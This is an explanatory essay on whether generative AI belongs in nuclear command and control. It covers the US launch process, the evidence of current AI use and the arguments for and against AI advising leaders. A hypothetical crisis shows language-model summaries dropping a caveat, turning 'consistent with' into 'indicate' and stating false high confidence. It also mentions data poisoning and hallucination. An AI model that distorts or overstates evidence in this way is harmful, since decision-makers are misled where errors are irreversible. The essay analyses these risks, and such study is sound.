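# Generative AI and nuclear decisions: the arguments for keeping AI out, the evidence and the objections

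## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where generative AI could enter

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content. The most familiar kind is the language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, which developers train to produce text. As armed forces adopt these tools, a dispute has grown over what role, if any, they should have in decisions about nuclear weapons. Many researchers, campaigners and officials want to keep AI out of these decisions. Others would let it inform a decision that a person makes, and some doubt that such systems will ever control nuclear weapons.

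Nuclear command and control means the people, authority and procedures by which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications, means the sensors, computers and links that serve those decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) calls the first "the ways" and the second "the means"; Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports an estimate that American NC3 comprises 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a forecast that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The Pentagon is replacing many of these systems anyway, which is one reason the question of AI has come up now.

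### From sensor to launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how the process leading to such an order starts long before any crisis. The president issues guidance on what the nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. Military planners turn the guidance into targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The result is a set of ready-made strike options, the "black book", which stays near the president at all times. Planners at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, revise the options continually. If Russia dismantles some missile silos, for example, they take those silos off the target list.

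Infrared satellites would detect an attack first, because they can pick up the heat from a large rocket's plume. They send the data through ground stations to Strategic Command, to the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams then give their commanders a first judgement of how confident they are that missiles are on the way. Detecting and assessing a possible attack is called early warning. Later in the flight, radars at five sites, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, can confirm the track and estimate where the missiles will land. The military uses both satellites and radars because they rely on different physics, so a fault that affects one is unlikely to affect the other. It calls this principle "dual phenomenology".

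The next step is an emergency conference. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that advisers check the warning against other intelligence and gradually bring in more senior people, up to the president if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the duty commanders would probably skip these stages and call the president at once. The head of Strategic Command would brief the president on the strike options. Other advisers might be unreachable, and the president is free to ignore those who take part.

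When discussion turns to using nuclear weapons, the Pentagon command centre convenes a formal "nuclear decision conference". The president can pick an option from the black book, wait, or ask for a new option. Strategic Command can design a small new strike fairly quickly, a practice it calls adaptive planning, but a crisis would not leave time to design one with hundreds of weapons, partly because lawyers and planners must review every new plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of launch authority, the president needs no one's agreement to order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

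The president gives the order using the communications equipment in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries, and proves his or her identity with a code on a plastic card, which does not unlock the weapons. The command centre then converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews compare the message with codes in their own safes. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers each look after a squadron of 50 missiles. Two crews turning their keys are enough to fire, so the launch would go ahead even if the other three refused. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

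Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service give these timings:

| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect a launch | Almost at once |
| The president may join the conference | Minutes after the enemy launch |
| Radars pick up long-range missiles in mid-flight | 10 minutes after the enemy launch |
| The president considers the options and decides | Less than 10 minutes in all |
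| The command centre sends the order | 1 minute after the president gives it |
| US land-based missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after crews receive the order |
| US submarine missiles are ready to fire | 15 minutes after crews receive the order |
| Missiles from Russian territory arrive | 30 minutes after the enemy launch |
| Missiles from submarines near the US coast arrive | 15 minutes after the enemy launch |

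The usual range of 15 to 30 minutes is correct for the missiles' flight time, but the president has only the time left after detection, assessment and transmission. A president in a hurry might decide before the radars had added any information to the satellites' report.

The decision is rushed because America's land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, which an enemy can target, and because an attack could also cripple the command system. Launch on warning means firing on signs of an incoming attack, before it lands. The United States keeps that option open, but a president does not have to use it. Missile submarines might well survive a first strike, and bombers can leave their bases early, so a president could wait and retaliate after the attack. Critics of launch on warning fear that a president would act on a false alarm. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders reply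 that a president and advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

A slower crisis may be a more likely route to nuclear use than this half-hour, which is the focus of most public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons. According to Kehler, a president would plausibly raise the subject of nuclear weapons in a crisis with a nuclear-armed adversary, a regional war with one, or a regional war that has grown beyond anyone's expectations. Shanahan points out that leaders might then have days or weeks. Staffs would spend that time writing intelligence assessments, option papers and briefings, and language models are best at producing documents of that kind.

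### Who decides elsewhere, and what "in the loop" means

Practically all nuclear states give formal launch authority to a single leader, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, but custom varies more. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares the nine nuclear-armed states and finds that France and Russia come closest to the American model, in which one elected president decides alone. In Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel, the prime minister is expected to decide with others, even where the law would allow the prime minister to act alone. China's practice was also thought to be collective, though that may have changed under Xi Jinping, and little is known about North Korea.

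Their longer study, *The Finger on the Button* (2019), distinguishes authority from ability. A leader has the legal right to order a launch but must rely on the people who hold the keys and codes to carry it out. Those people have no right to launch on their own authority, and most states also require two people to act together. Even Russia's partly automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, needs someone to switch it on and keeps a person in the chain, according to Lewis and Tertrais.

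Diplomats and officers use three phrases to describe the human role in such a chain. With a human in the loop, a system cannot act unless a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, and a person can only stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no one can intervene. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the first definition to a 2012 Pentagon policy on weapons that select and engage targets. That definition concerns the moment of authorisation, so there would still be a human in the loop if a language model wrote the warning summary, ranked the strike options and drafted the president's briefing.

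### What a language model does

A language model works on text that software has cut into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every piece that could come next, based on the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers set the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, by having it predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing. They then adjust those numbers so that the answers score well with human raters or automatic checks. The same model can translate an intercept, condense forty reports into a page, write software or argue both sides of a policy.

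No step in that loop checks whether a sentence is true. The output is often true because true statements are often the likely ones. But where the training text was thin or the supplied documents are incomplete, the model still generates text, and it can produce a well-formed sentence with a unit number or date that no source contains. Engineers call this hallucination. Connecting the model to a search engine or a database lowers the risk without removing it, since the model can also misstate a document it has just retrieved. The model can attach "high confidence" to a false claim as easily as to a true one, because it generates that phrase by the same calculation, so readers cannot rely on the tone to spot errors. The software also usually picks each piece of text with some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers on different runs.

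Warning systems have used automation other than generative AI for decades. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes current systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. Some newer tools use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing one for the US Space Force. The tool uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile, and is meant to reduce false tracks.

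That tool is AI but not generative AI, because it only sorts its inputs into categories. Engineers can test it on recorded launches and count how often it errs in each direction, though they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack. A generated paragraph explaining why an adversary has dispersed its mobile missiles can't be checked against known answers in this way. Two experienced analysts might disagree about it, and it can mislead by omission even if every sentence is correct.

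### Where generative AI could enter

The earliest point at which generative AI could enter is intelligence analysis. Analysts could use a language model to translate, search and summarise reports whose conclusions later reach nuclear planners, even if NC3 itself contained no generative AI. Shanahan considers this a more immediate and underestimated risk than a machine with launch authority, because output from a general-purpose tool can pass into a broader assessment without attribution, and decision-makers may not know that AI shaped what they are reading. Shanahan would require explicit disclosure wherever generative AI has contributed to assessments behind nuclear options. Of the possible uses, this one requires the least technical capability and institutional change, so it is the most likely to come first.

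The second place generative AI could enter is the assessment of warnings. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, suggests in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a "frontier model", one of the most capable general systems, might be built into NC3 to combine intelligence faster and perhaps more accurately than people can. Saving a few minutes would make a large difference when fewer than ten are available. Agahi distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a genuine threat. The second task requires political and military context, so a language model's breadth would seem to make it more useful there than a sorting tool. But a written synthesis of satellite and radar data would not be independent evidence. Dual phenomenology protects against error because the satellite and the radar fail independently, and readers who treated the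 synthesis as a third source would be counting the same evidence twice.

The present system is visibly short of time for drafting options. If planners cannot design a large new strike during a crisis, software that proposes targets and writes up the plan would give a president more options. Vaddi imagines AI advising that some targets no longer matter for the political objective, or that other weapons have already destroyed them. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) describes the same possibility as a danger, in which people with little time to act are given a menu of countermoves "devised by algorithms". Either way, legal and military reviewers would have to keep up with the software or shorten their review to fit the time available.

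Using AI to advise the leader would require even less technical integration. American procedure does not limit whom a president may consult. An aide could ask a language model a question and bring the answer to the conference, or the president could ask it directly. Neither would require a change to NC3, so the system would contain no record of the AI's use.

Generative AI has least to offer in issuing and executing the order, the step that most alarms people. The launch message is short and rigidly formatted, the command centre can already send it in about a minute, and the crews compare codes and turn keys. A language model could take part only if someone connected it to the transmission system and gave it the codes, or replaced the crews' keys with software it could operate. Vaddi raises a subtler case for the distant future, in which a president might approve a strike option as a whole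 and autonomous weapons would then choose the moment and route of each attack. No US nuclear delivery system works that way now.

### What nuclear forces use today

The firmest public evidence is two statements from Strategic Command, made seventeen months apart. In October 2024 its commander at the time, General Anthony Cotton, said the command was developing "AI-enabled, human led, decision support tools" for complex and time-sensitive situations. 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* quoted those words and complained that the military gave no specifics. Cotton cited growing threats, cybersecurity and an overwhelming flow of sensor data as reasons for wanting AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reported the limit he set on its use: "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make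 those decisions for us."

On 17 March 2026, Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee in written testimony, which Kimball quotes, that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". He wrote that the software analyses and interprets "vast data streams", and he linked its adoption to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce.

Correll's testimony confirms that Strategic Command already uses AI, but it does not specify what kind. "AI and ML" covers everything from a track-sorting program to a chatbot, and the command also does a great deal of planning, analysis and administration outside the warning and launch chain. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though its arrival in neighbouring systems was "all but certain".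 Correll's testimony is newer and does not contradict that judgement. It is fair to conclude that Strategic Command relies on AI for analysis, but the public record does not establish that a language model assesses missile warnings or drafts strike options.

Other American projects are planned or in development, and are known mostly from press reports. Agahi, relying on *Defense News*, mentions the Northrop Grumman software and a plan, announced by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit in September 2026, for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* reported that the service was seeking a single AI interface to maintenance data for the Minuteman III, its land-based nuclear missile. The data is now scattered across some 60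 disconnected systems. The interface might well be generative, but it would be for mechanics. Air Force and Space Force officials have also talked of using AI to speed decisions and ensure that orders reach the forces. The War Zone's *This Is How the Military Wants AI to Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* quotes them as saying that people must always be in "or at least on the loop", a weaker standard than Cotton's.

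The evidence is clearer for conventional war. Agahi notes that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran. This could also affect nuclear decisions, as Shanahan worries, because the same sensors and intelligence networks can inform both kinds of war.

Much less information is available about the other nuclear states. Vaddi calls how each country is building AI into its armed forces "a well-kept secret". Declarations gathered by the Arms Control Association from Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan promise human control in various wordings, but none describes the software in service. Britain's 2022 declaration comes closest to addressing the subject. It guarantees political control of the country's nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which neither confirms nor rules out such use.

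## The case for keeping AI out of nuclear decisions

Governments disclose little about the AI in their nuclear forces, so people who want to keep AI out of nuclear decisions argue mostly from how the software fails and how crises unfold. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, has given the fullest recent version of this argument. In July 2026 he told an assembly of Nobel laureates near Rome that a handful of possibly irrational leaders can already order a nuclear strike, and that "we cannot allow computer hallucinations to complicate the equation."

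The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly drew more than 200 people, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The participants adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration. It states that the final decision to launch should "never be made by an automated system" and calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. A year earlier, the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) brought together about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts in Chicago. Citing "the fallibility of AI", its members called for stronger human control and more time for leaders to judge whether their information is reliable.

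The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, belongs to the same camp. Its board sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board put the clock closer to midnight than ever before. Its reasons included three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, a new arms race, the approaching end of the last US-Russian treaty limiting strategic weapons, climate change and biological threats. The board also worried about hallucination and about AI in defence generally, but it mentioned nuclear command and control only in recommending that Washington, Moscow and Beijing discuss guidelines. AI Frontiers' sceptical article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* therefore overstates AI's part when it attributes the clock's move to fear of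 AI in nuclear decisions.

### The argument step by step

The case has six steps. No one holder lays them out in exactly this order, but all of them draw on some or all of these steps:

1. Nuclear-armed states are adding AI to their nuclear operations.
2. AI systems make errors that are hard to foresee or inspect.
3. A crisis leaves little time to find those errors.
4. People under pressure tend to defer to a machine's output.
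5. One mistaken use of a nuclear weapon can grow into a general nuclear war.
6. Nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

There is good evidence that states are adding AI of some kind. Some of it comes from Strategic Command's own testimony. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also found signs of AI in all three countries, including in Chinese radars and early warning platforms, Indian production of nuclear-capable missiles, and American maintenance and stockpile work. The survey relied on official papers, technical journals, and press and industry reports, so it is better evidence of states' interest and direction than of what each system does in service.

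Much of that software is not generative. Participants at a February 2025 workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, reported that the United States uses older, rule-based AI to combine data for early warning. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), it was unclear whether the country was considering generative AI for its nuclear forces. Language models are arriving through ordinary office work instead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, notes that the Pentagon signed contracts with several language model developers in 2025 to give officers chatbot assistants, and that many officers were already using such tools informally. Saalman also lists the American national laboratories' use of OpenAI models.

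Generative AI matters most to the claim about errors. An engineer can trace a fault in a rule-based program to the rule that caused it, but no such rule causes a language model's hallucination. In September 2025, Shanahan judged language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Models have improved quickly since then, so an argument based only on their error rate would weaken every year.

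A more durable version of the argument is that AI models perform unevenly. Participants at a second roundtable, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), called the models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks, unexpectedly poor at others and sensitive to context. A model's high average score therefore gives a planner little assurance about the next case, and real nuclear crises are too rare to test it properly. Kimball adds that an adversary could corrupt the data a model learns from, which is known as data poisoning. Shanahan worries that when several models feed their outputs to one another, small errors could combine in ways that no one programmed or expected.

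The president would be short of time to decide even without computers. Advocates of AI often say it would help, since faster analysis should leave the president longer to think. But some participants in the 2025 workshop expected this extra time to disappear, because faster analysis would encourage faster decisions on all sides. A panellist at the 2026 roundtable went further and argued that delay is useful in itself, because diplomatic messages pass slowly between people and the wait gives both governments a chance to hold back.

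The 2025 participants also pointed out that a state can create decision time without AI. The Rome signatories would do so by lowering alert levels and abandoning launch on warning. This seems to me an incomplete answer, since a president may want both these changes and better analysis. Still, it means that anyone who offers AI as a way to gain ten minutes should have to show that such changes could not gain hours.

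Deference to machines is also older than generative AI. The Federation of American Scientists workshop heard that many studies show people following a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to, and its participants feared that staff who rely on software will lose the skill to work without it. Language models add fluent, confident prose to this problem. The editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) argues that AI systems are known for "projecting confidence when they are wrong", and that a commander given a menu of machine-made options may overlook a more creative way out.

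The last two steps concern nuclear weapons and would hold even if human error had started the war. Kimball claims only that there is "no guarantee" a war will stay limited once a state uses nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed adversary. No such war has happened, so nobody can reliably estimate the risk. The argument does not depend on whether language models favour escalation, which researchers have tested in wargames, because a convincing false report could lead even a cautious person to escalate. If smoke from burning cities cools the climate, the war could harm people well beyond the countries fighting it.

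Most technologies become safer because engineers learn from accidents. American reactor regulators, for example, greatly expanded their research into calculating accident risks after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). A nuclear-armed state might not get the chance to learn from such an error. When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announced a panel on the subject, it asked how anyone can build confidence in machine learning "when a single error could have irreversible consequences". Shanahan's answer is the precautionary principle, under which those who want to introduce a technology must first show that it is safe.

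### A hypothetical crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in the third week of a conventional war. At six in the morning, one state's infrared satellite records heat at four of the enemy's mobile missile bases. The duty analyst writes that the heat is consistent with crews preparing to launch. The analyst adds that the sensor has given false readings since a fault two days ago, so nobody should rely on the finding until a radar satellite passes over at noon.

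A language model condenses this report and 39 others into one page. Its line on the bases reads, "Heat signatures at four sites indicate launch preparations." The model has dropped the report's second sentence and changed "consistent with" to "indicate", though it has made nothing up.

Meanwhile, a regional headquarters has written its own report from the same satellite data, and its software has left out the same warning. Another model drafts the morning intelligence assessment from both summaries. Because they agree, it states with high confidence that multiple sources point to an imminent launch, although both summaries rely on the same faulty satellite data.

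Planners now ask their software for options, and it lists a conventional strike on the bases, the dispersal of nuclear bombers, and a small nuclear strike. It doesn't list waiting until noon, because the only sentence that mentioned noon is gone. An adviser has forty minutes before the leader's conference and could open the original reports, but nothing on the page gives a reason to check them or shows that a machine wrote it.

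The leader rejects the nuclear option and orders the conventional strike, which looks like the restrained choice. The radar satellite has not yet passed over when the enemy sees missiles heading for its nuclear forces. The enemy cannot tell whether this is the start of an attempt to disarm it, and its leader must decide whether to fire the remaining missiles or risk losing them.

People made every decision in this story, so both states kept their promise of a human in the loop. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary by Nikita Gryazin, sets a more demanding minimum. Decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The leader in the story had the authority to disregard the assessment but did not know there was anything to challenge.

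Saltini and Pan suggest analysing such a failure with an event tree, a method from reactor safety. The analyst starts with one fault, here false threat data, and estimates the chance that each safeguard in turn will miss it. Take some invented figures. An automatic cross-check misses the error one time in ten, the operators one time in ten, and the leader's advisers one time in ten. If the three safeguards fail independently, the error reaches the leader once in a thousand cases:

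0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But if the operators and advisers all read the same summary, an error that passes the cross-check will probably get past them too. The chance of an error getting through is then close to one in ten, a hundred times higher. Adding people to the chain helps only if they can see something the summary left out.

A tired staff officer could also drop the same caveat. The difference is partly scale, because a single model may serve dozens of offices and make the same omission in all of them. Their agreement then looks like confirmation.

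### Three claims that need different reasons

"Keep AI out" covers at least three demands, though public discussion often treats them as one. The first is that AI must not launch nuclear weapons, the second is that it must not advise on their use, and the third is that it must stay out of the conventional systems linked to them. The reasons for one demand do not always support the others.

| Reason | AI must not launch | AI must not advise | AI must stay out of linked conventional systems |
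|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are hard to foresee or inspect | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the output reaches nuclear staffs |
| People defer to machines | No, since no person is deciding | Yes | Yes, where the output reaches nuclear staffs |
| A person must answer for the decision | Yes | Only if the advice settles the matter | No |
| An attack on a shared network can look like an attack on nuclear forces | No | No | Yes |
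| Better tracking of hidden missiles encourages a first strike | No | No | Yes |

The ban on automated launch has the widest support and the simplest justification. At the signing in Rome, Cardinal Baldo Reina said that "no machine, no algorithm, and no autonomous system" belongs at the centre of decisions on humanity's survival, according to ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*. His objection is moral as well as technical, so it would still apply to a perfectly reliable machine. Shanahan considers automated launch one of the gravest risks but also one of the easier ones to prohibit.

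Like the hypothetical crisis, the story of General George Lee Butler bears on the use of AI for advice. *Which Way to Armageddon?*, from Angry Planet, retells it. As the last head of Strategic Air Command, Butler reviewed its 12,500 targets one by one and came to believe that much of what he had taken on faith was mistaken or morally intolerable. Software could scan the same list in an instant, but it would not have the change of heart that Butler had.

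Yet even Kimball does not demand that AI stay out of all advice. He would bar it from choosing targets, both in standing war plans and in new plans made during a war. He would apparently accept it in early warning, provided that the software remains physically disconnected from launch authority. Disconnection would stop a program from triggering a launch directly, but it would not protect the leader in the hypothetical crisis, whom the error reached through people and documents.

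The claim about conventional systems rests on entanglement, the sharing of sensors, networks or weapons between nuclear and conventional forces. Kimball warns that a state might mistake a cyberattack on its conventional command network for an attack on its nuclear arsenal if the two were integrated. Software set up mainly for conventional operations might also contribute to an accidental nuclear launch. Shanahan argues that surveillance AI could undermine confidence in a second-strike force, the weapons meant to survive an attack and be used in retaliation, if it could reliably find mobile launchers and submerged submarines. A state that feared losing these weapons might strike first. This AI would mostly sort sensor data, so a ban on generative AI alone would not remove the danger.

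American policy makes the boundary harder to draw. Saalman points out that Washington promises "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force, so it is unclear which standard governs an aircraft or missile that can be used for either. Shanahan does not ask armed forces to give up AI in conventional operations, but he wants them to map how it could influence nuclear decisions, share the results with senior leaders, and impose limits or bans where the combined effects look too dangerous.

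Another reason to exclude AI from more than the launch order itself is the risk that its role will expand. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report warns of "function creep", in which a tool introduced for a modest purpose gradually acquires a more sensitive one. An office might adopt a language model to search maintenance records, then use it to summarise readiness, then to compare strike options. The report recommends a fresh review and authorisation before each change of role, a much weaker restriction than exclusion.

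### Where the holders disagree

They disagree most plainly about whether a human in the loop is enough. Kimball calls the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* similarly warns that heavy dependence on systems nobody can inspect could be dangerous even if a person always decides. The Rome signatories ask for "meaningful human control" without defining it, and governments have not settled its meaning either. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found no shared understanding of that phrase or of "human in the loop".

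The Chicago laureates called on every nuclear-armed state to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force, because people are fallible too. In the United States this would be a larger change than any rule about software, since the president currently does not need anyone else's agreement. In the hypothetical crisis, a second person would help only if they had read the analyst's original report.

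Saltini and Pan reject the approach of listing what is forbidden. They argue that promises to keep a human in the loop, or to exclude certain kinds of advanced AI, offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless someone calculates the remaining risk. They want states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as one in ten million per year, and adjust their systems until they meet it. They concede that this probability may be impossible to calculate with confidence, or that even the lowest achievable risk may be unacceptable. Either result would strengthen the case for keeping AI out, but would also cast doubt on the systems already in place.

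Experts disagree about how much AI to exclude from nuclear decisions. Austin Long, a former Pentagon strategic stability official now at MIT, contradicts Kimball on targeting in a paper for the 2026 Federation of American Scientists report. Long considers planning one of the less risky uses and notes that machine learning already helps to sort the satellite images behind much American targeting. He expects AI to add a modest risk of false alarms compared with today's semi-automated warning system. But he is more cautious about software that recommends a course of action than about software that displays the president's reference material, and he ranks autonomous redesign of an attack among the riskiest uses. The roundtable reached no single conclusion on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous.

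Mallory Stewart, a former US assistant secretary of state for arms control who attended the Chicago assembly, also fears that AI systems could be hacked or hallucinate. But she told Angry Planet that cutting AI off entirely "is also a problem". The Rome Declaration is compatible with both her view and Kimball's, because its proposed treaty would forbid only "reckless" integration. A government could sign the treaty while judging its own use of AI to be careful.

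## The case for letting AI inform a decision that a person makes

Many people who would never let a machine launch a nuclear weapon, including the recent heads of US Strategic Command, still want AI in the work that leads up to the decision. In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) wanted AI to inform leaders faster, and complained that staff still typed in data by hand and struggled to combine sources in different formats. Cotton also called for research into the risk of AI entering nuclear decisions indirectly, a risk that Shanahan wrote about a year later.

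Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, spoke at the same conference in August 2026. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he expects AI to flag signs of change long before an analyst could, which would leave more time to warn leaders. He also wants software that can quickly model military missions, and said the first nation to use AI fully and responsibly would gain "a profound, possibly existential advantage."

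Outside government, Depp and Scharre (2024) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A government that trusts its warning system and its ability to retaliate has less reason to rush a decision.

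Shanahan thinks AI could improve early warning, help inspectors check compliance with arms control treaties, and make warheads safer and more reliable. But Shanahan also thinks the risks would probably outweigh the benefits if AI greatly sped up nuclear decisions or reduced the human role in a launch. Better tracking of an adversary's forces gives earlier warning, but it also creates the first-strike danger described above.

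### Lin's five principles

The most systematic version of the case comes from Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who also sits on the board that sets the Doomsday Clock. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that AI is one more way of programming computers, and that nuclear forces use computers everywhere. Officers' word processors already suggest how to finish a phrase, and nobody objects. Giving AI the launch decision is, for Lin, absurd. Five principles are meant to guide choices between those extremes:

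1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command and control. Software may process sensor data, but it may not run the whole chain from satellite to confident recommendation, even if a leader then approves the strike. That leader would have no other information to go on.
2. Governments should judge AI together with the forces it serves. The same warning software might be tolerable in a state that relies on submarines and dangerous in one that might fire vulnerable silo missiles on warning.
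3. Governments should not rely on treaties to restrain their rivals' AI, because inspectors could not verify the limits. In practice this leaves rivals free to use AI even to hunt for submarines.
4. Each state can reduce the risk from its own AI by choosing uses that meet as many as possible of six criteria.
5. AI can strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously checks people who work with nuclear weapons for debts, drug use, security violations and other warning signs, and software could flag items for a person to review. It could also help to identify authorised staff, for example by the way they walk.

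The fourth principle is the main one that separates safer uses from riskier ones. Lin rates maintenance and targeting before a war as safer, and choosing targets in real time and recommending courses of action as riskier. The table extends the six criteria to four tasks.

| Criterion | Maintenance | Warning assessment | Option drafting | Advice to a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Usually | No | No | No |
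| Companies do something similar | Yes | For sensor checks | For route planning | Only loosely |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Minutes | Yes before a war, less during one | Minutes under attack, longer in a slow crisis |
| The output has a known right answer | Yes | For past launches, not for intent | For routes, not for a rival's reaction | Rarely |
| Work can continue without the AI | Yes | If crews keep their present tools and skills | If planners keep their skills | Yes |
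| Someone can prevent the worst result of a failure | Usually | Radars may contradict a false alarm | Reviewers may reject the plan | Not after a launch |

Lin gives no common scale for the criteria and advises policymakers to weigh them together. Simply counting them would be misleading, because whether people have time to catch a mistake matters far more than whether a company sells a similar product.

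### Maintenance

Predictive maintenance software estimates when a part will wear out, so mechanics can replace it just before it fails. This makes missiles, bombers and radars more reliable at lower cost. The software can wrongly flag a good part or miss a bad one.

Mechanics will usually notice the software's mistakes in time, because they can test the part on a bench and check their records to see whether its predictions come true. A fault that appears only when someone fires the missile is harder to catch. If the software missed the same defect across a whole fleet, a government could be wrong about how much of its force would work. Periodic test launches and ordinary inspections guard against that, as long as the government doesn't use the savings from the software as a reason to cut them.

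A language model that answers mechanics' questions could also misquote a manual. The remedy is to show the original page next to the answer, and a mechanic has time to read it.

### Warning assessment

The claimed benefits are larger here, but a mistake would also do more harm. Agahi describes two checks that AI could make beyond sorting tracks and combining data. It could compare the heat from a suspected launch with the recorded signatures of known missiles, and look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. The second check is attractive because technical failures caused several past false alarms.

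Both checks could miss a real launch. A new missile has no recorded signature, and Correll lists hypersonic gliders and weapons that travel through orbit among the systems that rivals are developing and deploying. A filter that removes more false alarms may also remove a real launch, so engineers have to balance the two errors.

A false alarm can also contain plausible data. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then displayed an attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor information would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a good training tape imitates all the data the sensors would produce. Software might have caught the error if it had a separate feed straight from the satellites and radars. Without that feed, someone had to consider more than the data on the screen.

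The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is more encouraging for AI. According to Depp and Scharre, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted a satellite warning because it showed suspiciously few missiles and the ground radars had not detected them. A program could easily check the warning against the radar data. Designers could also program in Petrov's other reason for doubt, that a real first strike would probably be much bigger. But they cannot foresee every piece of context that will matter next time.

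The wording of an AI system's output partly determines whether a person notices a mistake. Depp and Scharre imagine software that has learned to detect missiles being fuelled. An analyst who reads "fueling" may look for more evidence, but "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that the images may not support. A classifier can be limited to the label "fueling", whereas a language model writing a summary can change it to "preparing to launch", as in the hypothetical crisis described earlier.

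They also ask whether the Pentagon should require two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, to agree on any nuclear warning. This would help against a flaw in one model or an attack designed to fool it, but not if both systems received faulty data from the same satellite, so it could not replace the current rule of using two kinds of sensor.

### Drafting options and predicting a rival's response

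Planning before a war gives people the best chance to find mistakes. Software can search for the safest route for a cruise missile, for instance, and planners can check the result against maps, fuel limits and known air defences. Software can also test whether a plan still works if some weapons fail. Lawyers and commanders then have weeks or months to reject the plan. The main risk is that the software leaves out an option, as it did in the hypothetical crisis.

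The same tool becomes riskier once fighting starts, because a plan that would have had a month of scrutiny may get an hour.

Peters (2026) goes further in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. Peters, who runs a national security centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposes that the Pentagon use AI, including language models, to estimate how an adversary would respond to American strikes. The model would draw on profiles of Chinese leaders, China's assumed objectives, each side's forces and what each has at stake. Commanders would treat its forecast as one input and still choose the targets themselves.

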